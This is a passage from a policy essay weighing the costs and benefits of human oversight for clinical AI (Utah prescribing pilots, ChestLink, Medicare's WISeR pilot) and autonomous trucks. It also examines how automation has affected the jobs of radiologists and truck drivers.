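The retinal device gives a result in almost every case but misses about one in eight people who have the disease. That is acceptable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patient should return in a year, and many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. ChestLink misses very little, but only because it leaves more than nine in ten X-rays to a radiologist. In the Danish study, it missed 1 of 617 X-rays with critical findings, while the radiologists' original reports missed about 6%.

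Both studies compared the software with a separate expert reading of every patient's images. The Utah pilots have no comparable check. A separate reading is better evidence than agreement from a reviewer who has just seen the software's answer, but it is easier to get for a photograph than for a prescription renewal, where the only way to establish the right answer may be to wait and see how the patient does.

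Good trial results have not led to heavy use. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI retinal screening between 2018 and mid-2023, although about 30 million people in the United States have diagnosed diabetes. Their database did not cover every claim, but use was clearly small. Clinics may hesitate to buy a camera and train staff for a test they perform a few times a week.

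Where clinics do offer the test, it can help a lot. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to AI screening at their regular clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had the exam within six months, compared with 22% of the others. Public figures on ChestLink's use are scarce. Oxipit recommended a staged handover for ChestLink too, starting with a hospital's past X-rays, followed by a period in which radiologists check its reports.

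### Knowing when to escalate

ChestLink can work alone on a few cases because it is good at recognizing which ones are easy. Any system that escalates difficult cases needs this ability. Its confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. It also has to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong than in those it gets right. Software that is wrong in 1% of cases and reports 99% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which cases to send to a doctor.

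Many leading language models are poor at admitting that they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

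Suppose a renewal service gets 10,000 requests and its model can't handle 100 of them correctly. If it guesses on 59% of those and refers the rest to a doctor, 59 patients get a wrong decision. If it guesses on 4%, four do. For renewals, a slightly less capable model that guesses less often could therefore be safer than a more capable one.

The test only partly applies to medicine. Its questions are factual, and a model can more easily recognize that it has never learned a fact than that a patient has left out a symptom. However, developers can train or instruct a medical system to be more cautious than a general chatbot.

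They can also add fixed rules that don't depend on the model's confidence. Nolla's software must stop if the patient is pregnant, however high the model's confidence in its acne diagnosis. Such rules work well for dangers that someone has anticipated and the patient reports, but they don't help when a patient doesn't yet know she is pregnant or has a skin disease that looks like acne and that no rule covers.

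The office requires a pilot like Nolla's to miss none of these hard stops before it advances. A perfect score could mean little, though, because a group of 100 acne patients may include very few who should trigger one. The company could test the rules much more thoroughly with several hundred invented patients who should each trigger a stop.

### Scope creep

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, warned in a commentary on the Doctronic pilot that AI systems are prone to scope creep. Once an institution has accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change or extend it with much less scrutiny than at the start. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello said that most of Doctronic's drugs are low risk, but that people who agree to one use of AI soon find they have accepted much more.

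Utah has moved quickly. It began the year by letting one company renew prescriptions, then added Legion Health. In October it approved three more pilots, including Nolla's first prescriptions and a service from Expect Fitness that designs pelvic floor therapy (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Doctronic hopes to add injected diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Nolla's chief medical adviser would like to treat acne patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu.

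Expansion isn't necessarily creep, since each of these companies had to sign its own agreement and the state has also taken drugs off Doctronic's list. But a company can widen what its software does by changing the threshold for approval, without adding a drug or a disease.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found some of its escalations overcautious. That would spare some patients a delay. But the five-month results come from the cautious version, and a retuned version would renew some prescriptions that the cautious one would have sent to a doctor. Doctors should go back to reviewing those renewals before they are issued, even if the list of drugs has not changed.

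### Licensing software like a clinician

Some people think states should replace temporary pilots with a license. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical license to "something that is not human". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who spend years in training and testing. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

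Utah is drafting permanent rules of its own. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state posted on November 24 for the 2027 legislative session. It divides clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system acts first, following an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the case later.
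- An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis or start a treatment with no "meaningful review" at all.

A review counts as meaningful only if the provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives that output. Checking a 10% sample afterwards would not qualify, so a company could not call its software supervised in this sense just because doctors check some of its output.

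A license would suit software in some respects. A board could restrict the license to certain conditions, require regular retesting, and suspend it after serious errors. Software could also be tested far more thoroughly than people are, since it can work through thousands of cases in a day and every copy of the same version should perform about equally well.

But medical licensing relies on assumptions about people that don't hold for software. A doctor who passes an exam in March will have much the same abilities in April, while a company may have replaced its model by then. A medical license also covers many conditions, because examiners expect a doctor who can manage diabetes and asthma to recognize when a patient has something else, which software that does well on those two conditions may fail to do. So a license for software should name a version and an operating domain, and the company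 should have to show that each significant update is at least as safe as the version it replaces.

Suspending software would also differ from suspending a doctor, whose colleagues can usually take over the patients. If a licensing board suspended software that renewed prescriptions for half a million people, they would all need another prescriber at about the same time, so the state would be under pressure to leave faulty software running. The board would have to ask for a plan to handle those patients before it let a service grow that large.

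## What automation saves and what oversight costs

People come to depend on the money and time a large automated service saves, so a state would hesitate to suspend it. Human oversight reduces those savings. In trucking, a few remote workers cost little compared with the drivers they replace, but an observer in every cab costs about as much as a driver. In medicine, a doctor's review can be worth many times its price or cost more than the mistakes it prevents, depending mostly on how much harm a mistake would do.

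### The cost of a mile

American carriers spent an average of $2.336 a mile to run a truck in 2025, according to the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026), an industry research body. Driver wages and benefits made up $1.028 of that, or 44% (FleetOwner, *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*). Most of the other figures in the table come from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026).

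| Item | Cost per mile | Likely effect of removing the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | $1.028 | Replaced by software, remote staff and workers at terminals |
| Fuel | $0.482 | Small |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | Somewhat lower if the truck runs more miles a year, but sensors and computers cost extra |
| Repairs | $0.215 | Higher, because the sensors need upkeep |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | Lower if the trucks crash less |
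| Tires, tolls and other | $0.101 | Small |

Aurora plans to sell its software to carriers as a subscription from 2027. CFi.CN reported a target price above $0.85 a mile, so a carrier would save at most 18 cents a mile on the driver, or $43 on the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston. If local drivers spent an extra hour at each end swapping trailers, at $40 an hour, the swaps would cost $80, more than the carrier saved. On the 1,000 miles to Phoenix, the carrier would still save about $100 after paying for the swaps. Aurora therefore has a good reason to avoid the swaps by delivering straight to customers' premises, and it expected such deliveries to provide most of its revenue in 2026.

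The bigger gain could come from extra mileage, because the 11-hour limit on a trucker's driving doesn't apply to software. The average truck covered 85,991 miles in 2025, or about 7,200 a month. Aurora's trucks for the carrier Werner were averaging over 4,000 miles a week (more than 17,000 a month) in spring 2026, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

Those miles were actually driven, but by a few trucks on good routes. Aurora's claim that carriers will more than double their revenue per truck is a forecast, as is the "several-fold higher profit" on long routes in its *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*. The 11-hour limit explains only part of the gap in mileage. A trucker who averaged 60 miles an hour for 11 hours a day, 250 days a year, would cover 165,000 miles, nearly twice the actual average. Trucks also stand idle while drivers wait at loading docks or take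 days off, and ATRI noted that many were parked in 2025 because there wasn't enough freight, which automation would not fix.

Driving more miles a year also lowers the cost per mile only for expenses that depend on time. A carrier would have to replace a truck that lasts a million miles after nearly 12 years at the average mileage, but after less than five at Aurora's. Aurora designed its new sensors and computers to last a million miles too, so each $100,000 they cost adds 10 cents a mile. The company forecasts that this hardware will cost less than half as much as the first generation.

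Fuel savings are likely to be modest. A driverless truck doesn't have to stop for a driver to sleep, so it can drive a little slower and still arrive sooner. It also doesn't idle overnight to keep a driver warm, but its computers use power. Someone still has to fill the tank, and in pilot programs Aurora is also paying for truck-stop staff to do this, according to Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

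For now, Aurora loses money on every load. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2 million and spent $7 million providing the service, not counting research and development. It forecasts that 200 trucks will bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At its target of about $2 a mile for full haulage, each truck would have to cover 200,000 miles a year.

### Trucks per worker

Oversight can use up the whole labor saving. If each person on duty oversees *n* trucks and costs as much per hour as a driver, labor costs $1.028/*n* a mile. The developer and the carrier have to share the saving in the table, and hardware and other support still have to be paid for out of it.

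| Trucks per worker on duty | Labor cost per mile | Labor saved per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.03 | None |
| 2 | $0.51 | $0.51 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.82 |
| 20 | $0.05 | $0.98 |
| 100 | $0.01 | $1.02 |

One remote worker for every 20 trucks saves 95% of the labor. Giving that worker 100 trucks saves another four cents a mile, but leaves a fifth as many people to respond when an ice storm or a blackout stops the whole fleet. Requiring one worker per 20 trucks would therefore add very little cost. Permanently employing the 30 people per 100 trucks from the ice storm example would cost 31 cents a mile. Training dispatchers and other office staff to help in an emergency would be cheaper.

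A carrier that keeps an observer in every truck pays for both the person and the software. In July 2026 Paccar still did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. A truck with an observer might run more miles if that person could rest while it drove. Otherwise it would have to pay for itself through fewer crashes, which looks difficult. ATRI found that fleets of more than 1,000 trucks spent 7.6 cents a mile on insurance premiums, 5.4 cents on losses they covered themselves and 3.6 cents on litigation. Even software that prevented every crash would save them only about 17 cents a mile. Crashes also do harm that carriers don't pay for, so the truck could still be worth having for society, but carriers would have little reason to buy it.

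### Cheaper care, or any care

Savings are harder to add up in medicine, which has no standard unit like the mile. Some come from clinicians' time, and in the MASAI trial radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Patients can also save money and time. Nolla's acne subscription costs $4.99, while an American without insurance will often pay more than $100 to see a dermatologist and may wait weeks for the appointment.

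That price is hard to sustain if doctors review every case. At $200 an hour, a three-minute review costs $10, twice the price of the subscription. Nolla can absorb this cost for the first hundred patients, but its business probably depends on reaching the point where doctors check only a sample. The company therefore has a strong financial interest in the results of its own pilot.

The largest benefit may go to people who would otherwise get no care. In the trial of eye screening for young people with diabetes, everyone in the AI group had the exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. If 100 patients in each group had retinal disease, software with the 87% sensitivity found in the earlier trial in adults would flag 87 of the 100 in the AI group. A specialist who never made a mistake would find 22 of the 100 in the other group, because the other 78 would not turn up.

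This argument applies only to patients who would otherwise have gone without an exam. Someone who would have kept the specialist appointment gets a less accurate exam, and a company has a strong incentive to describe its customers as people with no alternative. Flagging a disease also helps only if the patient then gets treatment.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if the harm it prevents, minus the harm it causes through wrong overrulings, is greater than its cost. With *e* (the machine's error rate), *c* (the share of errors caught) and *f* (the share of correct answers wrongly overruled) as in the earlier formula, the condition is:

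*ecH* − (1 − *e*)*fh* > *k*

Here *H* is the average harm from a machine error, *h* is the average harm from wrongly overruling the machine, and *k* is the cost of the review.

The table applies this to two invented cases. In both, the doctor catches 70% of errors, wrongly overrules 3% of correct answers, and takes three minutes at $200 an hour. In the second, the software decides whether a scan shows cancer, and its errors are missed cancers.

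| | Acne cream | Possible cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Harm from an error | $100 | $100,000 |
| Harm from a wrong overruling | $20 | $500 |
| Harm prevented per review | $1.40 | $700 |
| Harm caused per review | $0.59 | $15 |
| Net benefit per review | $0.81 | $685 |
| Cost of review | $10 | $10 |

Reviewing 1,000 acne prescriptions would cost $10,000 and prevent about $810 of harm. Reviewing 1,000 scans would cost the same and prevent $685,000 of harm. The $685,000 figure is probably too low, because American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

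A rule that a doctor must review everything once would spend too much on the acne and too little on the cancer. Suppose a second doctor reading the scans would catch half of the errors the first one missed. That would prevent another $135,000 of harm for another $10,000, so a health service that dropped the acne reviews could put the money to much better use. (It would have to move money and not people, since dermatologists don't read mammograms.)

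The comparison doesn't depend much on the price put on illness, which some people object to setting at all. For $10,000, the doctor would correct either 14 wrong creams or 7 missed cancers, at about $700 per cream or $1,400 per cancer. Hardly anyone would pay $700 to avoid a few weeks of the wrong cream, but a rule that requires the review makes somebody pay it.

The acne result would reverse if each error caused more than about $760 of harm, the point at which the $10 review breaks even. An error involving a pill that can cause birth defects would easily do more harm than that.

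This calculation counts only a review's benefit to the patient whose case is reviewed, so it undervalues checking a sample. In the earlier example, doctors checked 100 of 1,000 prescriptions a month, which at $10 each would cost $1,000. If a faulty update raised the acne software's error rate from 2% to 10%, it would do an extra $8,000 of harm a month. The sample would probably reveal the problem in the first month. If the problem would otherwise go unnoticed for a year, sampling would prevent about $88,000 of harm. A year of checking would cost $12,000, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of such an update in any year was more than about one in seven.

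### Errors that are hard to undo or to see

Checking decisions afterwards works well when harm builds up slowly. If a wrong tablet does $5 of harm a day and the patient would take it for 30 days, a doctor who spots the mistake the next morning prevents $145 of the $150. If the first dose could be fatal, a review the next morning might prevent nothing, so the case for checking the prescription beforehand is much stronger. At highway speed, there is no time to review a truck's decisions before it acts on them, so the money for oversight has to go into testing before the trip.

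A clinic knows how many minutes its doctors spend on reviews, but it may not hear about a missed cancer for years, or ever, if the patient goes to another hospital. When errors are this hard to detect, a manager who relies on the available figures will see the time spent on review but very little of its benefit.

The software's error rate is also uncertain. Suppose a clinic thinks its cancer software is equally likely to be wrong on 1% of scans or on 0.01%. If the rate is 0.01%, review does slightly more harm than good, and continuing it wastes about $18 a scan, including the doctor's time. If the rate is 1%, stopping review loses $675 a scan. The clinic should keep reviewing until it has better evidence, because the possible loss from stopping is much larger and just as likely.

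### When one group saves and another bears the errors

The rule adds up costs and harms as though they fell on the same people. With the acne app they mostly do, because the patient who pays $4.99 instead of $100 is also the one who may get the wrong cream. In trucking they don't. Aurora and the carriers would keep most of the saving at first, though competition might pass some of it on through lower prices. A motorist whom a truck hits has gained little from the truck's low costs. (The same motorist would gain a lot if driverless trucks turned out to crash less.)

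The gap is wider in a pilot run by Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are over 65 or have disabilities. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, not to diagnose patients. Since January 2026, doctors in six states who want to be sure of payment have had to request approval in advance for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. Traditional Medicare had rarely required this. Six technology companies use AI to assess the requests.

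There is a serious case for the pilot. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order more than patients need, as even a critic, Yaver (2026), acknowledged in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*. An official estimate put spending on services with minimal benefit at up to $5.8 billion in 2022, according to Knowles (2026) in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, says needless procedures can also cause pain, bleeding and infection. It adds that the pilot excludes emergencies and leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, and that doctors with good records will be able to earn an exemption.

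CMS also sensibly lets the software approve requests by itself but requires a clinician to review every denial. A wrong denial can leave someone in pain, which is worse than the money wasted by a wrong approval, so reviewers can do the most good by checking denials.

However, the reviewer works for a company that profits from denials. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, says Medicare pays the companies a share of what it saves, calculated from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". CMS tries to offset this incentive. A company gets nothing for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and it must process repeat requests at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies that score badly, and can remove them from the program.

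The pay cuts look too small to deter wrongful denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the program's records, and those it obtained show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands, and correctly denies 1,000 requests, for $100,000. If it also wrongly denied 500 and patients overturned a fifth of those, it would be paid for 1,400 denials and collect $126,000 even after a 10% cut. Only the cost of repeat requests or the threat of removal would give it a financial reason to stop the wrongful denials.

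#### Delays and missing treatments

Many of the complaints are about delay. CMS promised answers within three days. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals were taking 15 to 20 days in April, up from one to three before the pilot, and almost 100 patients were waiting for injections, according to Senator Cantwell's office. EFF found one request still unanswered after 83 days. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he learned only when he reached the clinic that he needed approval. The clinic then wanted him to make a third trip to fill in a form, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

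The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. One told CMS it had fixed most causes of its backlog, and another told CMS its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. Hanson pointed out that CMS's warning letters to four of the six companies show a regulator doing its job and don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use of treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization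 program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), so the pilot probably caused the drop. The data included patients who weren't on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients could have been larger.

Neprash said the key unanswered question was whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Some of it may only have been delayed, since the drop was largest in the first three months, when the backlogs were worst, and then shrank.

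Even if all the missing care was wasteful, the pilot could cost more than it saves. Suppose 100 patients would have had injections costing Medicare $1,000 each, and 15 of them no longer do. Medicare saves $15,000, some of which goes to the company. But doctors have to request approval for all 100, and at $50 of staff time each, that costs them $5,000. If the other 85 patients wait two extra weeks in pain, and a week without pain is worth $100, the delay costs them $17,000. The total cost is $22,000, and none of it appears in Medicare's accounts. If the company answered within three days, the delay would cost patients about $3,600, and the pilot would save more than it cost. AI should be good at fast approval, so much of this harm is avoidable.

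The national savings may be limited too. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy organization KFF, predicted a modest effect in the first year. Most of the spending on the targeted treatments goes to skin substitutes for wounds. That spending is growing largely because prices are rising, and prior approval does not control prices.

Congress may end the pilot before anyone settles these questions. The law funding the government expires on December 11, 2026, and in June a House committee backed a ban on funding the program. If the pilot survives, CMS could pay the companies a fixed fee per request, which would remove their incentive to deny. CMS could also approve a random sample of the requests the companies wanted to deny, then compare those patients' pain and later treatment with those of patients whose denials stood. The extra treatments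 would cost Medicare a little money, and the comparison would show how often the companies were denying care that patients needed.

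## Jobs and skills of drivers and doctors

Most of what a carrier saves by removing drivers is their pay, so truckers have good reason to worry. Radiologists have heard similar warnings for ten years, yet the United States now has more of them and they earn more. The tasks left to people after automation, and the number of people able to do them, partly explain this.

### When the remaining tasks gain or lose value

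In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared two office jobs that computers changed in superficially similar ways. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
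|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

When automation removes a job's easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the hard tasks has the opposite effect, because more people can do the job. Autor and Thompson found this pattern across 303 occupations. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because businesses need only so much bookkeeping.

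*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which one bad step spoils the rest. (The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.) Automating one task in such a job gives the worker more time for the others, which can make the worker more valuable.

Suppose a job has four steps, all of which must go right, and a worker has an hour to do it. The worker spends 15 minutes on each step and gets each right 80% of the time, so the whole job succeeds 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If a machine takes over one step and also gets it right 80% of the time, the worker can spend 20 minutes on each of the other three and gets each right 90% of the time. The job then succeeds 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.9³). Even if the machine got its step right only 60% of the time, the job's success rate would still rise slightly, to 44% (0.6 × 0.9³).

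Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to automation, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate job losses when tasks are linked like this. This holds only if the employer lets the worker spend the extra time on the remaining steps. In the example, the employer could instead keep 15 minutes for each remaining step, get the same 41%, and have three people do the work of four.

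### Ten years after Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, said "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected software to outperform radiologists within five years.

Anyone who took the advice lost a lot of money. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* put average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period.

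In March 2026, there were about 4,333 open radiologist posts, which took an average of 130 days to fill, according to Fortune. Hospitals offered 1,241 training positions in diagnostic radiology that year, 31 more than in 2025, and filled 97.6% of them, down from 98.4%, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

Rising demand is the most obvious explanation. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Americans had 93 million CT scans in 2023, about 30% more than in 2007. According to Issue Number One (2026), people over 65 have at least twice as much imaging as everyone else, and doctors' fear of lawsuits leads to more imaging. The supply of radiologists has not kept up, which RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes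 for Change* blamed on early retirements and too few federally funded training positions. A limit on training positions also helps explain why so much of the extra demand led to higher pay.

Radiologists spend only 36% of their working time reading images, according to Works in Progress. The rest goes to other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the work of reading screening mammograms by 44%. If it did the same for every kind of scan, it would save about 16% of radiologists' time, which a few years of growth in imaging could absorb. Hinton's advice was about careers, although Fortune noted that he has since said his prediction was only about image analysis.

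The law protects radiologists too. For example, federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", a view that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes. An essay titled *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that the prospects of workers whose customers may not legally hire a substitute are a poor guide to everyone else's. The economist Gans, who was present when Hinton made the remark, made a related point about calling radiologists the canary in the coal mine, noting that a canary can die for reasons other than gas. Jobs can also survive for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as legal protection.

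The law probably hasn't been the main obstacle to automating radiology so far. Europe already allows ChestLink to be used without a radiologist, but it can handle fewer than one chest X-ray in ten. As software improves, more of the demand for radiologists will depend on the legal barrier. Today's employment figures are also weak evidence about a career that starts now, since a medical graduate who began training in 2026 will finish after 2030 and may work until the 2060s.

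### Long-haul and local truckers

A little over two million Americans drive heavy trucks, but many work locally, delivering fuel, concrete or groceries and sleeping at home. Driverless trucks mainly threaten long-haul jobs.

Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who has worked as a trucker, estimated in *Driverless?* (2018) that automation put 294,000 long-distance jobs at high risk. About 211,000 were with truckload carriers, which move full trailers for one customer and have trouble keeping drivers. The other 83,000 were much better-paid jobs, often unionized, with parcel companies and carriers that combine several customers' freight.

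In *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022), Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav counted hours of driving instead of jobs and assumed a hub model. Automated trucks would affect up to 94% of long-haul hours, or roughly 500,000 jobs, if they could run in all weather across the country. They would affect about 10% of hours if they could run only in the southern states where companies were testing them.

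The estimates differ mostly because Viscelli picked out the kinds of carrier that suit automation, while Mohan and Vaishnav's upper figure assumes that nearly all highway freight is suitable. The 10% figure is more useful for the next few years, given where Aurora and Kodiak operate.

New local jobs would replace only some of the lost ones. On the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, software would take over about 15 hours of driving, and swapping the trailers might add two hours of local work. The pay for this work is harder to predict. Reversing into a tight dock takes more skill than holding a lane, so by Autor and Thompson's reasoning the local driver's pay might rise. But they assume that the remaining tasks stay together in the old job, and the hub model splits them up. Local work also suits people unwilling to live in a cab for weeks, and the larger supply of drivers could hold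 down pay. Viscelli feared that many of the new jobs would resemble port trucking, where drivers often work as poorly paid contractors.

### Is there a shortage of drivers?

Supporters of automation often say it will fill vacant driving jobs. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026) cited a shortage of 80,000 drivers in 2021, projected to pass 160,000 by 2030. The figures come from the American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers. Its president, Chris Spear, has told Congress that autonomous trucks will not displace drivers, according to *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* (Transport Topics).

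In *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?* (2019), Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco disputed the claim that there is a driver shortage. They found that truckers' pay and employment respond to demand much as they do in other manual jobs, so higher pay should attract more drivers. At large truckload carriers, though, turnover averaged 94% a year between 1995 and 2017, so these companies are always recruiting, however many people hold a license. The owner-operators' association has long argued that the problem is keeping drivers.

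William Hall, who runs a trucking company at the Port of Oakland, describes a similar problem in *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (Rodríguez, 2026). He says the biggest problem is "finding drivers, it's keeping drivers". So there is a shortage of people willing to do long-haul truckload work at current pay, which is different from a shortage of truckers. The 2021 figure is also out of date, since carriers parked many trucks in 2025 for lack of freight.

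Many truckload drivers would have quit anyway, so counting jobs overstates the harm from automation. But the 83,000 drivers in the better jobs tend to stay, so turnover doesn't reduce the harm to them.

### California's fight over the empty cab

California has had the longest political dispute over these jobs. In 2023 its legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a human safety driver in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years. The Teamsters union sponsored the bill and highway safety groups backed it, while technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023).

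Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) called it unnecessary because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could already regulate the trucks. He also told the state's labor agency to develop recommendations on the effect on jobs. A year later the legislature tried again with AB 2286, which would have kept a person in the cab until at least 2030, according to Land Line's *California governor again rejects limitation on autonomous trucks* (2024). The bill also called for a report on safety and employment. Newsom vetoed it too, and in *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) he refused to choose between protecting workers and encouraging innovation.

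California's DMV lifted its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles in April 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 500,000 test miles in each phase. Only 100,000 of the required miles have to be in California, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, so an established company might get through fairly quickly. The permits that Aurora and Kodiak received in August cover the first phase. They bar testing on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless the truck is taking a direct route, Popa reported.

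The Teamsters' lawsuit is about procedure. Teamsters California (2026) argues that the DMV avoided a required economic study by using a process meant for rules with an impact of less than $50 million in the first year. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and expected no job losses. Riquelmy reported in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million.

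The union may well be right about the study. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) opposes the lawsuit but concedes that the procedural point may have merit. It objects that the union wants the rules repealed, not just studied. The larger cost estimate, though, depends on truck companies investing in California, including by hiring test drivers and technicians. The rules could easily create more jobs than they destroy in the first year, because every test truck needs a driver.

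The longer-term figures in the dispute are too simple. The complaint says that the trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 jobs. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) puts the figure at about 400,000, which includes self-employed drivers. This larger figure exceeds Viscelli's estimate for the whole country and can be right only if automation also takes over most local driving. The DMV's claim that no jobs would be lost is just as hard to defend once companies reach commercial service.

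The lawsuit may not decide the matter. Xavier Becerra won the election for governor in November 2026, according to KQED's *Governor* (2026), and had promised during the campaign to reverse the truck rules. Congress could then override California by passing the BUILD America 250 Act.

### Should an oversight rule protect jobs?

Becerra will have to decide what a rule requiring a person in the cab is for. If the observer cannot take over in time, the rule does little for safety and mainly preserves a job.

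Requiring a human observer in automated trucks is an expensive way to protect truckers' incomes. At $1.028 a mile and an average of 86,000 miles a year, a driver costs a carrier about $88,000 a year. Paying a displaced trucker two full years of wages and benefits would cost about $177,000 once, while the observer costs $88,000 every year the rule lasts. The rule would also draw new people into a job that exists only because of the rule. If legislators call the rule a safety measure, the public may believe that the observer can prevent crashes.

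The union can fairly reply that displaced workers rarely get the two years' pay. Retraining is often promised, but its record is mixed. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms suffered lasting losses of about 25% of their earnings. A rule that keeps driverless trucks out gives drivers bargaining power, which they lose once the trucks are running.

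West Coast dockworkers used that kind of leverage well in 1960, when their union agreed to let employers mechanize the ports. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered workers and paid about $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay.

A charge on driverless miles could do something similar for truckers. Suppose each driverless truck runs 200,000 miles a year, the work of about 2.3 drivers, and lasts a million miles. A charge of ten cents a mile would raise $100,000 over the truck's life, or about $43,000 for each driver it displaced. Carriers would object, because the charge would take more than half of the 18 cents a mile they might save on the driver at Aurora's target price, but it would be a tenth of the cost of an observer.

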